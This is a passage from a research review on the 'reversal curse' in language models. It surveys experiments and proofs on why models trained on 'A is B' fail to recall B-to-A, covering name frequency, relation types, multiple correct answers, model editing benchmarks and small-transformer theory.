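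The results for twin towns suggest that some models accept statements too readily. In the rarest band, with the frequent name first, Llama3.1-8B accepted 88.8% of the pairs in question form, while the much larger OLMo2-32B accepted only 17.6%. Llama may have learned more twin-town pairs, but probably not five times as many. Qwen accepted 39.3% of the same pairs when they were phrased as questions and 83.4% when they were phrased as statements.

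A tendency to agree with sentences that begin with a famous name could explain why models score higher when the more frequent name comes first. A general tendency to agree can't explain this by itself, because it would raise the scores in both orders. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues asked models to compare entities by some quantity, such as the lengths of two rivers, and found that the answers often contradicted numbers the models could supply. The researchers attribute this partly to heuristic biases, which gives some reason to take the famous-name explanation seriously.

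The border results count against the simplest version of this explanation, because a bias towards any sentence that starts with a famous name should affect those results too. To test for subtler versions, one could pair Diego Maradona with people who aren't his siblings and ask about each false pair in both orders. If a model accepted more of the false statements that began with "Diego Maradona", at least part of the apparent knowledge would be bias.

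He and colleagues still had a good reason to ask for judgments. If a model has to produce the missing name, the two directions can differ in difficulty just because one has more correct answers. When the prompt contains both names, the claim is the same in either order. But their results don't show whether a model could have produced the famous name from the obscure one, which is what GPT-4 had to do with Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

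### Missing text, a weak cue or a habit of word order

When a name occurs more often, the text is more likely to state facts about the person or place in both orders. The model also learns more about the name itself, which should make it a better cue, and the name probably begins more sentences. Each of these would narrow the gap in the way He and colleagues observed, so the entity counts don't distinguish between these main explanations.

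The weak-cue explanation is somewhat plausible. A model that has seen "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" only a handful of times may have learned little about her, and the words in her name also belong to many other people. A forum post, *The "Reversal Curse": you still aren't antropomorphising enough*, attributes the whole effect to this kind of salience and compares it to an asymmetry in how people recall associated items. Models also handle rare entities less well in general. *ComparisonQA* (2025) uses matched questions that differ only in whether the entity is frequent or rare, and reports that models, including GPT-4o, are much less robust on the rare ones.

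But Experiment 1 shows that a weak cue can't be the whole explanation. The invented names in its two one-order subsets were equally rare, yet GPT-3 could almost never produce a description from a name unless the name had come first in the training text. Berglund and colleagues note that people also find backward recall harder than forward recall, but say they know of no effect this stark in people.

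Golovneva and colleagues also tested a small model on real celebrities. It did equally well in both directions after standard training. After reverse training, which included text that put the parent first, it found the celebrity from the parent more often (10.4% with ten tries) than the parent from the celebrity (3.8%). These scores are low, and a famous name may be easier to produce, but the result is hard to explain if the parents' obscure names were the main obstacle.

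In Ai2's *Olmo and equivalent facts* (2025), Yuan He and colleagues prefer a third explanation. They call the distribution of the training data "one root cause" of the inconsistency. They conjecture that frequent entities appear more often as the subjects of sentences, and that because subjects usually come first, models learn facts better in that order. However, they didn't count subjects and objects, and their conjecture could mean two things. If text about Diego Maradona's family usually puts him first, then it contains few statements in the other order, and this is the missing-text explanation again. Alternatively, models may have learned that sentences generally start with the more famous party, and apply this even to facts they have read in both orders.

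To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to count how often the training text states each fact, as well as how often it mentions each name. Berglund and colleagues suggested a similar approach in 2023, using the method of Kandpal and colleagues to find facts that the training text states in only one direction. Researchers could then compare people who are mentioned equally rarely but whose names come first in different numbers of statements about the fact. If those numbers made no difference, missing text would be the wrong explanation. A training experiment could test the weak-cue explanation directly by adding hundreds of sentences about an invented parent that never mention the child. If the model then became better at naming the child, the parent's name would have become a stronger cue, since the added text did not mention the relationship.

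## Does the kind of relation matter?

When an autoregressive model is trained on a fact in one order, the kind of relation seems to matter much less than the order of the names. Reversal fails for descriptions, family relations and comparisons alike. But the relation affects what else the model has to know to answer the reverse question, and some apparent tests of reversal mainly measure that extra knowledge.

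### Four kinds of relation

| Kind | Training text | Reverse question | What the model must know about the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" | Who composed "Abyssal Melodies"? | The description fits exactly one person |
| Symmetric | "Ann is married to Ben" | Who is married to Ben? | Marriage holds in both directions |
| Inverse pair | "Ann's father is Ben" | Who is Ben's child? | If Ben is Ann's father, Ann is Ben's child |
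| Sequence | One line of a song, then the next | Which line comes before this one? | What "before" means |

In every row, the model must also be able to produce the first item when given the second, which training in one order doesn't teach.

In theory, the reversal curse can arise even for symmetric relations, which look like the easiest to reverse because the wording stays the same and only the names change places. Zhu and colleagues derive it for four-token sentences made of one entity, two tokens that together mean "is the friend of", and another entity.

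With an inverse pair such as parent and child, the relation word changes as well. Ma and colleagues treat a relation and its inverse as separate inputs to a simplified model. They prove that after training on the forward relation alone, the model scores the correct answer to a reverse question no higher than any wrong one, because the weights that would connect the question to its answer are still zero. But their model has no earlier training on language. A real model has been trained on a lot of text about parents and children, which might help it answer the reverse question.

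A sequence differs from the other three kinds of relation because the answer is a line of text, not a name. When given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 almost never produced the preceding one, and a misunderstanding of the word "preceding" is unlikely to explain this.

### The relation word or the order of the names?

"Ann's father is Ben" and "Ben's child is Ann" differ in both the relation word and the order of the names. In *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested these two differences separately. They trained four copies of Llama-7B, each on a different phrasing of the same 1,513 facts about real celebrities and their parents. They then asked each model eight kinds of question, varying the name given and the relation word.

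In the table, A is the child and B is the parent. The training sentences used "father" or "mother" as appropriate. Each figure is the percentage accuracy, averaged over two ways of asking the question.

| Training sentence | Forward question, same relation word | Forward question, other word | Reverse question, same word | Reverse question, other word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's father is B | 99.7 | 93.2 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
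| A is B's child | 98.7 | 71.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| B is A's father | 96.4 | 98.5 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| B's child is A | 99.1 | 98.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

A model trained on "A's father is B" could usually answer "Whose child is A?", although its training sentences about A never used the word "child". It had therefore learned how the two words relate. But when the question named B and asked for A, the model nearly always failed, even if the question kept the word "father".

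The 71.2% arises because "A is B's child" doesn't specify whether B is the father or the mother, so the model lacked the information to identify which parent was A's father. A fair test has to allow for inverses that lose information in this way.

These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one family of relations. The celebrities are real, so Llama may already have known some of the reversed facts, which could explain the few correct reverse answers. Neither limitation makes much difference to a gap of roughly 70 to 98 points.

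*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) takes a different view of the reversal curse, arguing that sentences in natural language are rarely reversible, even when they look symmetric. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" means something different when the two illnesses are swapped. "Night and day" suggests a stark contrast, while "day and night" suggests something that never stops. This is a good reason for a model trained on ordinary text not to treat every sentence as reversible.

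That may be why models don't learn to swap names indiscriminately, but it doesn't explain the results for parents and children. A model trained on "A's father is B" doesn't need to treat any rearranged sentence as true to answer "Whose father is B?" The answer is A, the other name in the original statement.

### Factorization

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, describe the problem without mentioning relations at all. A factorization is a way of breaking the probability of several things occurring together into a series of predictions. For a city and a country, there are two:

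p(city, country) = p(city) · p(country | city)

p(city, country) = p(country) · p(city | country)

Both must give the same result if the probabilities are consistent. Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 1%, and France a probability of 90% once it has seen Paris. The probability of the pair is then 0.9%. If the model gives France a probability of 2% on its own, consistency requires it to give Paris a probability of 45% once it has seen France, because 2% of 45% is also 0.9%. A model trained only to predict the country from the city might give Paris 0.01% instead. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

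Kitouni and colleagues say that a model suffers from the "factorization curse" when it has learned a distribution under one factorization but gets a different result under another. The reversal curse is the case with two entities. A sequence of D tokens can be predicted in D! different orders, more than 3.6 million for ten tokens, and ordinary training uses only one.

This account predicts that a model will struggle with any kind of relation if the question requires it to predict in an order it hasn't practiced. It also treats a question as equivalent to the statement it came from, apart from the order. Kitouni and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, since a question adds words.

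### WikiReversal

To test the idea on realistic text, Kitouni and colleagues built a dataset called WikiReversal from Wikipedia passages and a knowledge graph, which is a database of facts in the form "entity, relation, entity". They kept only facts whose first entity came before the second in the passage, and turned each fact into a forward and a reverse question. For example, one passage says that the financier Agostino Magliani was a native of Laurino, so the forward question is "Where was Agostino Magliani born?" and the reverse question is "Who was born in Laurino?"

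The researchers also removed facts whose questions had more than one answer in the dataset, along with relations that occurred fewer than 500 times. This left 42,479 facts and 31 relations.

The study compared ordinary next-token training with two kinds of masked language modelling. One always hid 15% of the tokens, while the other hid a random share each time, so the model sometimes had to restore a whole name and sometimes most of the passage. Mistral 7B was already pretrained, while the other three models had about 100 million parameters and were trained from scratch.

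All the models were trained on every passage and 80% of the questions. The researchers split the questions in two ways. In the joint split, they withheld both the forward and reverse questions about each test fact. In the separate split, they chose the forward and reverse test questions independently, so the training data usually included the question about the same fact in the other direction. The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent.

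| Training | Forward, joint split | Reverse, joint split | Forward, separate split | Reverse, separate split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, next token | 21 | 5.2 | 20 | 9.0 |
| Small model, next token | 14 | 4.3 | 28 | 6.2 |
| Small model, 15% masked | 3.4 | 2.7 | 29 | 10 |
| Small model, random share masked | 11 | 7.9 | 66 | 46 |

In the joint split, Mistral answered forward questions correctly about four times as often as reverse ones. Its reverse accuracy was about the same at the start of finetuning, so it learned almost nothing from the passages that it could use in reverse. Kitouni and colleagues suggest its original training text may have included some of these facts in the other order.

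Random masking narrowed the gap, but 7.9% is still a poor score. In the separate split, the same method reached 46%, while the small next-token model reached only 6.2%. So an explicit question and answer in one direction helped a lot with the other direction, but only when the training method made the model predict both entities. (The small next-token model's forward score also doubled, which is odd because the added text gave the entities in the other order. Mistral showed no such gain.)

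The WikiReversal results can't show which relations reverse best, because Kitouni and colleagues report only accuracy pooled across relations. Birth names and aliases make up about a fifth of the facts, and marriages less than 3%. Some reverse questions are strange, such as "Which populated place has a total area of 109.74?" Others have several correct answers in the real world but only one in the dataset.

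### Relations that a model should not swap

Kitouni and colleagues used a separate synthetic test for non-reciprocal relations such as liking, where "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice.

Each training statement linked three entities in a chain, A ⇒ B ⇒ C. The researchers then asked what B points to (C) and what points to B (A). A model that treated the arrow as symmetric had no basis for choosing between A and C.

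Next-token training on the original statements taught the models only the forward direction. When the researchers added unmarked copies with the entities in reverse order, accuracy was 54% forward and 53% in reverse, and the model gave the entity from the wrong side in 44% of cases. Adding marker tokens around the reversed copies raised accuracy to 100% in both directions. Random masking also reached 100% in both directions, without reversed copies.

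Jeon and colleagues warn about this "over-reversal." To avoid it, a model must recover the earlier entity and keep track of the relation's direction.

### Understanding an inverse relation is a separate skill

Some tests measure only whether a model can work out the direction of a relation from information in the prompt. *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called ConvRe, built from 17 relations and 1,240 facts. ("Converse" means inverse.) ConvRe leaves out symmetric relations because reversing them changes nothing.

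Each prompt defines a notation. In the normal version, "(x, has part, y)" means that x has a part called y. In the converse version, it means that y has a part called x. The model then has to match an expression such as "(?, has part, hilt)" to one of two English sentences, or an English sentence to one of two expressions.

With the normal definitions, GPT-4 scored 98.7% on the first task and 93.6% on the second. With the converse definitions, it scored 22.7% and 17.1%, below the 50% that guessing would give. Qi and colleagues conjecture that larger models rely more heavily on memorized patterns, which here conflict with the definition in the prompt.

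A follow-up partly supports this. On a subset of 328 facts, the researchers replaced names such as "has part" with the neutral "relation R", and GPT-4's scores with the converse definitions rose to 56.1% on the first task and 51.2% on the second. The familiar names therefore explain why it did worse than chance, but it still didn't apply the definition reliably without them. On the same subset, worked examples with written reasoning and a hint raised its score on the first task to 93.0%, but its score on the second was only 52.7%.

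ConvRe provides little evidence about ordinary inverse relations, because it redefines familiar words to mean their opposites. A model could fail it and still correctly answer that a hilt is part of a sword. The results also come from an early 2023 version of GPT-4.

Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, used the ordinary meanings. They collected 5,457 sentences covering 27 inverse relation labels from the FewRel and TekGen datasets. For each sentence, they asked five fairly small open models for the relation from one entity to the other, then for the relation in the opposite direction. The models chose among the correct label, its inverse and an unrelated label.

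They report macro-F1. For one label, the F1 score combines precision (how often the model is right when it chooses the label) with recall (how many of the label's cases it finds):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all the labels, weighting each equally. This keeps the most common label, "child", from dominating the result. The table shows the scores in percent, with the original names and no label descriptions. "Head" and "tail" are the datasets' terms for the two entities in a fact.

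| Model | FewRel, head to tail | FewRel, tail to head | TekGen, head to tail | TekGen, tail to head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7 | 67.3 | 21.1 | 36.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.3 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9 | 2.7 | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7 | 52.9 | 28.7 | 27.6 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 36.6 | 47.7 | 38.8 | 25.0 |

Neither direction is harder in general. In a comparison across models, relation pairs and prompt types, scores on FewRel were significantly higher for tail-to-head questions, averaging 54.1 against 35.0 for head-to-tail. On TekGen with the original names, the difference was not significant. Head and tail don't correspond to the order of the names in the sentence, so these gaps don't measure the reversal curse.

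The low scores may partly reflect ambiguous labels. One example sentence describes Niels Bohr and his son Aage. The expected relation from Aage to Niels is "child", presumably because Aage is Niels's child. But the description that Efeoglu and Paschke supply in some prompts defines "child" as a relation in which the subject *has* the object as a child. Under that definition, the answer should be "father".

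A model that understood the sentence but read the labels that way would score close to zero in both directions, as Mistral and Qwen2.5 did on FewRel. However, adding the descriptions raised Qwen2.5's tail-to-head score on FewRel from 2.7% to 69.6%, which this explanation wouldn't predict. Without the descriptions, Qwen2.5 may have given answers in a form that the scoring didn't count.

Efeoglu and Paschke also replaced the names, first with invented ones and then with "XXX" and "YYY". Without label descriptions, the average score fell from 42.5 to 39.6 and then to 37.7 on FewRel, and from 55.2 to 55.0 and then to 52.8 on TekGen. (The software left some names unchanged in the invented-name version, and Efeoglu and Paschke didn't check how many.) A model has no stored fact to recall about XXX and YYY, yet the scores fell by less than five points, so the models must have been relying mostly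 on the sentence itself.

A model's score on such a test therefore wouldn't show whether it could name Niels Bohr when asked for Aage's father, or Aage when asked for Niels's son.

### Stored facts, relation by relation

Few researchers have compared relations using facts stored in a model's weights. Next-token training failed on all four benchmarks that Coda-Forno and colleagues used, which include comparisons as well as identities. Reverse results were slightly better for Jeon and colleagues' parent-child facts and Lampinen and colleagues' category hierarchy.

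These results don't support a ranking of the relations, because the names, the number of training sentences and the length of the answers also differ between relations. A fair comparison would use the same model and the same invented names for every relation.

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues proposed studying three more types: spatial relations, logical implications and relations among more than two entities. The evidence on spatial relations is indirect. WikiReversal includes facts about locations and regions but pools them with its other facts, and He and colleagues' questions about shared borders tested only recognition. Results on comparisons are probably the best guide. Turning "The cup is on the table" into "The table is under the cup" requires swapping the entities and using the opposite word, just as turning "more dangerous" into "less dangerous" does. Next-token training failed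 on those comparisons, so it would probably fail on spatial relations too.

For implications, Berglund and colleagues give the pair "X implies Y" and "Not X implies not Y", but the second doesn't follow from the first. Rain implies a wet street, but the absence of rain doesn't imply a dry street, because someone may have washed it. The valid inference is "Not Y implies not X", and a model that inferred "Not X implies not Y" would be making an invalid reversal. A test of implications would also have to separate difficulty with negation from difficulty with order.

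Their example of a larger relation is "Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan are in the same group." The four names can appear in 24 orders. If the training text uses only this one, a model learns to predict Dan from the other three but isn't trained to predict Alice from Dan. The three-entity chains in Kitouni and colleagues' test don't cover this case, because each link in a chain joins only two entities. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Coda-Forno and colleagues tested it, and none of the three teams tested the kind of implications Berglund and colleagues meant.

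## What happens when one entity has many correct partners?

If a reverse question has many correct answers, a model can know all of them and still rarely give the one the researchers expected. For example, "Where was Ann born?" has one answer, but "Who was born in Paris?" has thousands, so a low score on the second question doesn't by itself show a reversal curse.

### Counting the partners

Ma, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing*, use a standard division of relations into four classes:

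| Class | Example | Forward question | Reverse question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Paris is the capital of France | One answer | One answer |
| One-to-many | Apple developed the iPhone | Many answers | One answer |
| Many-to-one | *Hamlet* was written by Shakespeare | One answer | Many answers |
| Many-to-many | Tom Cruise acted in *Top Gun* | Many answers | Many answers |

Reversing a many-to-one relation makes it one-to-many. A model asked what Shakespeare wrote could answer *King Lear* or *Macbeth*, and a test that accepted only *Hamlet* would mark it wrong. When the forward relation is one-to-many, the reverse question has fewer correct answers than the forward one, which could partly hide a reversal curse.

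### What a perfectly consistent model would do

Let A be a person and B the city where that person was born. Bayes' rule gives

P(A | B) = P(B | A) · P(A) / P(B)

The probability of the person given the city equals the probability of the city given the person only if the person and the city are equally likely to come up. They usually aren't, because a city with many natives comes up much more often than any one of them.

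Suppose a model has learned about 1,000 equally prominent natives of a city and assigns probability 1 to each one's correct birthplace, so P(B | A) is 1. Among statements about birthplaces, the city appears 1,000 times as often as any one native, so P(A) / P(B) is 1/1,000. A consistent model that spreads its answers evenly therefore names any particular native 0.1% of the time. It scores 100% on forward questions and 0.1% on reverse ones, even though it has no reversal curse.

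Taking only the model's most likely answer doesn't help, because the model would give the same name every time, and that name would be the expected answer for only one of the 1,000 facts. More generally, the probabilities of k correct names can't add up to more than 1, so a model's average score across all k facts can't exceed 1/k.

The partners don't have to be equally likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a parent has three children, and one is a film star who appears in 98% of the statements that link the parent to a child. A consistent model would name the star 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The extra correct answers would then barely lower the model's score on a test that expects the star's name, but they would greatly lower its score on a test that expects a sibling's name.

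This makes siblings a poor explanation for GPT-4's 33% in the celebrity-parent test, where the expected answer was always the celebrity. GPT-4 also had ten tries per question. Even if every parent had three equally prominent children, a consistent model that picked one at random on each try would name the celebrity at least once 98% of the time (1 − (2/3)¹⁰).

Berglund and colleagues also report a separate figure of 28%, which supports the same conclusion if it is the average over single answers. On the questions where GPT-4 named the celebrity at all, it would then have done so in about 85% of its answers. A model choosing among siblings at random would have been much less consistent.

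### Judging a statement instead of supplying a name

He and colleagues asked for judgments instead of comparing the probabilities of the two missing names, which have to match only if the relation is one-to-one.

Borders show why their approach works. Gibraltar's only land neighbor is Spain, but Spain has several. Asked to name a neighbor, a consistent model would always answer "Spain" for Gibraltar but might rarely answer "Gibraltar" for Spain. But "Gibraltar borders Spain" and "Spain borders Gibraltar" are equally true, so the model should be equally likely to accept either statement. If it accepts one more often than the other, the number of neighbors can't be the reason.

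Asking for a yes-or-no answer doesn't test recall, and the answer carries much less information than a name would. A model that guesses will be right about half the time on a balanced set of statements, but it would almost never guess an obscure name. A "no" also doesn't show whether the model would have ranked the missing name second or thousandth.

### BAKE: a benchmark that separates the classes

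Ma, Gu and colleagues studied model editing, which changes particular facts in a model's weights without retraining it. In one edit, they changed the ending of "Paris is the capital of" from "France" to "England", then tested whether the model completed "The capital of England is" with "Paris" instead of "London".

Their benchmark, BAKE (Bidirectional Assessment for Knowledge Editing), has two parts. The first contains 4,694 edits to 25 one-to-one and one-to-many relations, whose reverse questions should have a single answer. This part tests sentence completions and yes-or-no judgments. The second contains 3,184 edits to 20 many-to-one and many-to-many relations, and tests only yes-or-no judgments.

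The two parts separate reverse questions with one answer from those with many, but the researchers don't report results for each of the four classes. The table shows results for ROME, an editing method that finds where a model stores a fact and changes some of the weights there. A completion counts as correct if the new answer has a higher probability than the old one, and a judgment counts as correct if "yes" has a higher probability than "no". The first three columns come from the single-answer part.

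| Model | Forward completion | Reverse completion | Reverse judgment, one answer | Reverse judgment, many answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 98.74% | 3.44% | 32.25% | 22.38% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 98.01% | 2.80% | 33.89% | 28.73% |
| LLaMA-1 (7 billion) | 99.19% | 0.20% | 33.75% | 38.62% |
| LLaMA-2 (7 billion) | 99.70% | 0.26% | 40.78% | 42.55% |

Reverse completion almost always fails, even though these questions should have only one answer. This is unsurprising for ROME, which stores the new fact under a key taken from the model's representation of the subject, here "Paris", and adds nothing under "England". Ordinary finetuning did no better, scoring 97.72% forward and 0.21% in reverse on LLaMA-2.

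The number of correct answers has no consistent effect on judgments. The two older models did worse on relations with many answers, while the two LLaMA models did slightly better. Ma and colleagues suggest that these relations are harder to judge in reverse, and that larger, more capable models overcome the difficulty. But the cause is unclear, because GPT-J, one of the older models, is almost as large as the LLaMA models, and the two parts of BAKE also contain different relations and facts.

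### The old answer is still there

BAKE's reverse completions are harder than the reverse questions about invented celebrities because the model must prefer the new answer to one it already knows. The researchers kept only edits for which the unedited model preferred the old reverse answer, so every model started at 0%. The edit adds the claim that Paris is the capital of England without denying that London is. A weak link from England to Paris could form without changing the score.

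The average probabilities suggest that any such link was very weak in LLaMA-2. The old answer led the new one by 34.00 percentage points before editing with ROME and by 33.86 points afterward. In GPT-J the lead shrank more, from 19.58 points to 16.54.

A smaller lead doesn't always mean that the model has learned the reversed fact. After edits with a method called KN, GPT-J got 41.08% of reverse completions right, far more than with ROME, but only 38.99% of forward ones. On facts the edits should not have changed, the correct answer's average lead fell from 8.01 points to 1.34. KN seems to have damaged the model's existing knowledge, which made the old answers easier to beat.

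The judgment scores also need caution, because "yes" is always the correct answer after an edit. On the single-answer part, unedited LLaMA-2 favored "no" by an average of only 0.32 percentage points. A small general shift towards "yes" could therefore change many of its answers, even if the model had learned nothing about the particular fact.

A later version of the study also tested a method that puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. LLaMA-2's reverse completion score was 45.79%, and its judgment scores were 76.45% for relations with one reverse answer and 69.98% for those with many. GPT-J's judgment score was lower for relations with one reverse answer (67.54%) than for those with many (73.84%), so again neither kind was consistently easier. Reversing a fact in the prompt is evidently harder when it contradicts one in the weights.

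BAKE classifies whole relations, so its classes can miss exceptions. One edit makes Norodom Sihanouk the husband of Hazel Hawke. When the model is then asked for his spouse, the expected answer is her name. But Sihanouk, a former king of Cambodia, had several wives, so that question already had more than one correct answer before the edit.

### How to score a question with many answers

Two hypothetical models are tested on the city with 1,000 known natives. The first is perfectly consistent. The second can name only one native, a famous person whom its training text mentioned both before and after the city, and has no link from the city to the other 999. The table gives each model's expected score under four methods.

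| Scoring method | Consistent model | Model that can name one native |
|---|---|---|
| One expected answer, averaged over all 1,000 facts | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Any correct answer | 100% | 100% |
| Share of all natives it can list | Up to 100% | 0.1% |
| Share of natives with a higher likelihood than a matched outsider | Near 100% | About 50% |

The first two methods don't distinguish between the models. Accepting any correct answer is fairer to the consistent model, but it lets the other model pass without reversing anything. It also requires a complete list of correct answers, which may not exist for a real city.

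Asking for the full set separates the two models, but it also tests whether a model can produce a long list. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) found that a model asked to list, for example, a country's cities first raises the probability of all the answers, then suppresses those it has already given. A model that has learned the links could therefore still get a low score because it repeats itself. Names already in the list might also help it recall others, so a high score wouldn't prove that the city alone was enough of a cue.

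Comparing likelihoods avoids the need for a list. The wrong names have to be matched for frequency and length, because a common or short name may be more likely after any prompt. Another way to allow for this is to divide each name's probability given the city by its probability without that information. Bayes' rule can be rearranged as

P(A | B) / P(A) = P(B | A) / P(B)

For a consistent model, this ratio is the same in both directions, however many partners an entity has. Suppose the model knows a million equally prominent people, including the 1,000 natives. Being given the city raises a native's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, and being given the native's name raises the city's probability from one in a thousand to 1. Both are 1,000-fold increases. With real models, though, a neutral prompt for measuring P(A) and P(B) would be hard to find.

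### Which published gaps could this explain?

WikiReversal is probably the most affected of the datasets discussed so far, because it includes questions such as "Who was born in Laurino?", which can have several correct answers. Mistral's reverse score of 5.2% may therefore be somewhat too low. Multiple answers probably don't explain the whole gap, because a small model trained with random masking reached 46% on the reverse questions when its training data also included most of the corresponding forward questions.

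The 1/k limit gives a rough check on other results. When Guo and colleagues finetuned Llama-7B on celebrities and their parents, its best reverse score was 6.5%. A consistent model would score that low because of multiple answers alone only if each parent had about 15 equally likely children.

Other designs avoid the problem from the start. In Experiment 1, Berglund and colleagues intended each description to fit only one person. In the biography experiments that gave all six details about a person, a second correct name was also unlikely. Calderon and colleagues screened their pairs of forward and reverse questions for suitability.

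The strongest check is whether a model trained differently can answer the same reverse questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* used the invented celebrities and required each name to match exactly one description. After next-token training on name-first facts, Llama-7B scored 67.33% on forward questions and 0% on reverse ones. GLM, a 2-billion-parameter model, also scored 0% on reverse questions after next-token training, but it scored 88% when the researchers trained it to fill in missing stretches of text, so the answers could be learned from the data.

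The same check supports the results of Coda-Forno and colleagues, who counted only one entity as the correct answer to each reverse question. Masked language modelling scored 100% on their Simple Reversal questions, which it couldn't have done if those questions had many equally good answers.

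## Can a model learn the inverse rule and apply it to new facts?

Small models can learn an inverse rule when trained from scratch on many simple invented facts. Models that have to spell out names token by token have mostly failed. One finetuning method works on a pretrained model, but it needs a specially written sentence for every fact.

The strict test trains a model on some couples in both orders, such as "Ann's husband is Ben" and "Ben's wife is Ann", and on others in one order only, such as "Carol's husband is Dan". To say who Dan's wife is, the model has to learn from the first group how "husband" and "wife" are related, then apply this to a fact in its weights. Experiment 1 gave GPT-3 a small opportunity to do this by including some facts in both orders, but this did not help it reverse the others.

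### Why the simplest transformer fails

Zhu and colleagues proved that a very simple transformer always fails this test. Its training sentences have three tokens, "A → B" or "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. The transformer has one layer, and in this version the latest token gives no weight to itself. After reading "A →", the model therefore bases its prediction on A alone. Its scores form a table Y, and the probability that the next token is x is

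p(x | A →) = exp(Y[A, x]) / Σ exp(Y[A, x′])

where the sum runs over all M tokens in the vocabulary. Every entry starts at zero, and each training sentence changes only its first entity's row. Suppose the model trains on Ann and Ben in both orders but on Carol and Dan only as "Carol → Dan":

| First token | Score for Ann | Score for Ben | Score for Carol | Score for Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | low | high | low | low |
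| Ben | high | low | low | low |
| Carol | low | low | low | high |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dan never came first in a training sentence, so his row is still all zeros and the model gives every token the same probability, 1/M. More example pairs wouldn't help, because each one changes only its own two rows.

The assumptions do much of the work here. The arrow has no effect on the prediction and no two entities share a row, so the model has nowhere to store a rule about arrows. Zhu and colleagues' other proof allows some sharing. Its entities are random vectors, and a single matrix of weights serves them all. Let L be the loss on the training facts and L_rev the loss on the reverse of the test fact, both at training time t. For any small ε, if the vectors have enough dimensions, then with high probability

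L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

If ε is 0.01, training could cut the loss on the training facts to a millionth of its initial value, and the reverse loss would still be at least 87% of its initial value. The result also applies to models that start from pretrained weights, provided they haven't yet learned the new facts. But random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so this model behaves almost as if each entity had its own row again.

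The researchers also ran the test on a 24-layer transformer with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They used 140 example pairs, 60 test pairs and a vocabulary of 800. Across ten runs, the model learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than uniform guessing on the reversed test pairs. This result is harder to dismiss than the proofs because the model uses most of its weights for every token.

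### Symbols succeed where names fail

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, got the opposite result with the same kind of model. They gave each entity a single symbol with its own learned vector, and used six relations with their inverses. They trained the models on both directions of every fact about one set of 2,500 to 100,000 entities, but on only one randomly chosen direction of each fact about a second set.

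Wang and Sun measured mean reciprocal rank, which scores a question 1 if the model ranks the correct answer first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. On the missing directions, models with 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.81 and 0.975. Because an answer that isn't ranked first scores at most 1/2, a mean of 0.81 implies that the model ranked the correct entity first at least 62% of the time, and 0.975 implies at least 95%. The scores are slightly inflated because Wang and Sun trained for 3 million steps and reported the best checkpoint on the test questions. Still, a model choosing at random among thousands of entities would score close to zero.

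The researchers then replaced each symbol with a two-token name, like a first and last name. Each first or last name belonged to ten different entities. With 50,000 entities in the first set, accuracy on the missing directions fell to 0.0%, regardless of model depth.

The facts were the same, so the failure must come from how the model reads and writes names. Wang and Sun connect it to the binding problem, cognitive science's term for how a brain or network combines scattered information into a single thing. They propose two causes.

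One is inconsistency between the model's two representations of a name. The lower layers represent a name the model reads, and the upper layers represent a name it is about to write, as in the mechanism Grosse and colleagues proposed. Ordinary training doesn't force the two to match.

The other is entanglement, meaning that learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about another. Let a and b be the representations of two people, and let α and β be the activity of the hidden units that produce them. If L is the loss, a training step of size η changes a by

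Δa = −η‖α‖² · ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) · ∂L/∂b

The first term is the correction for a. The second is the correction for b, which also affects a whenever the same units respond to both names. If α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (1, 0, 1), then ‖α‖² is 2 and α·β is 1, so b's correction has half the weight of a's. The names of two people who share a first name could easily overlap this much.

To test these ideas, Wang and Sun built models that predict the representation of the answer instead of its tokens. The shallowest scored 0.864, but a model with 3 lower and 18 upper layers scored only 0.230, which fits the idea that the leakage builds up from layer to layer. Adding a memory layer that keeps the names apart raised the scores a lot. It didn't help ordinary models that predict tokens, which suggests that inconsistency is the more basic obstacle. The researchers had to know in advance where in the network each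 entity's representation would be, so these designs aren't exceptions to the curse for ordinary language models.

### Turning a matrix around

*Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports successful reversal in models that do write out names. The researchers trained 206-million-parameter transformers from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people, using eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. For 500 families, the training text stated all 36 facts about each family. For the other 500, it left out the 12 facts about fathers and mothers, and the researchers tested the models on those. For example, a model read "Cody Scott Wall son Julian Scott Wall", meaning that Cody's son is Julian, and then had to complete "Julian Scott Wall father".

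The outcome depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Kim and colleagues tried nine values, with three runs each. All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. With weight decay below 1.0, the models did poorly on the missing facts. At higher values, some runs reached nearly 100% while others still failed, and runs at the same setting differed only in their random seed.

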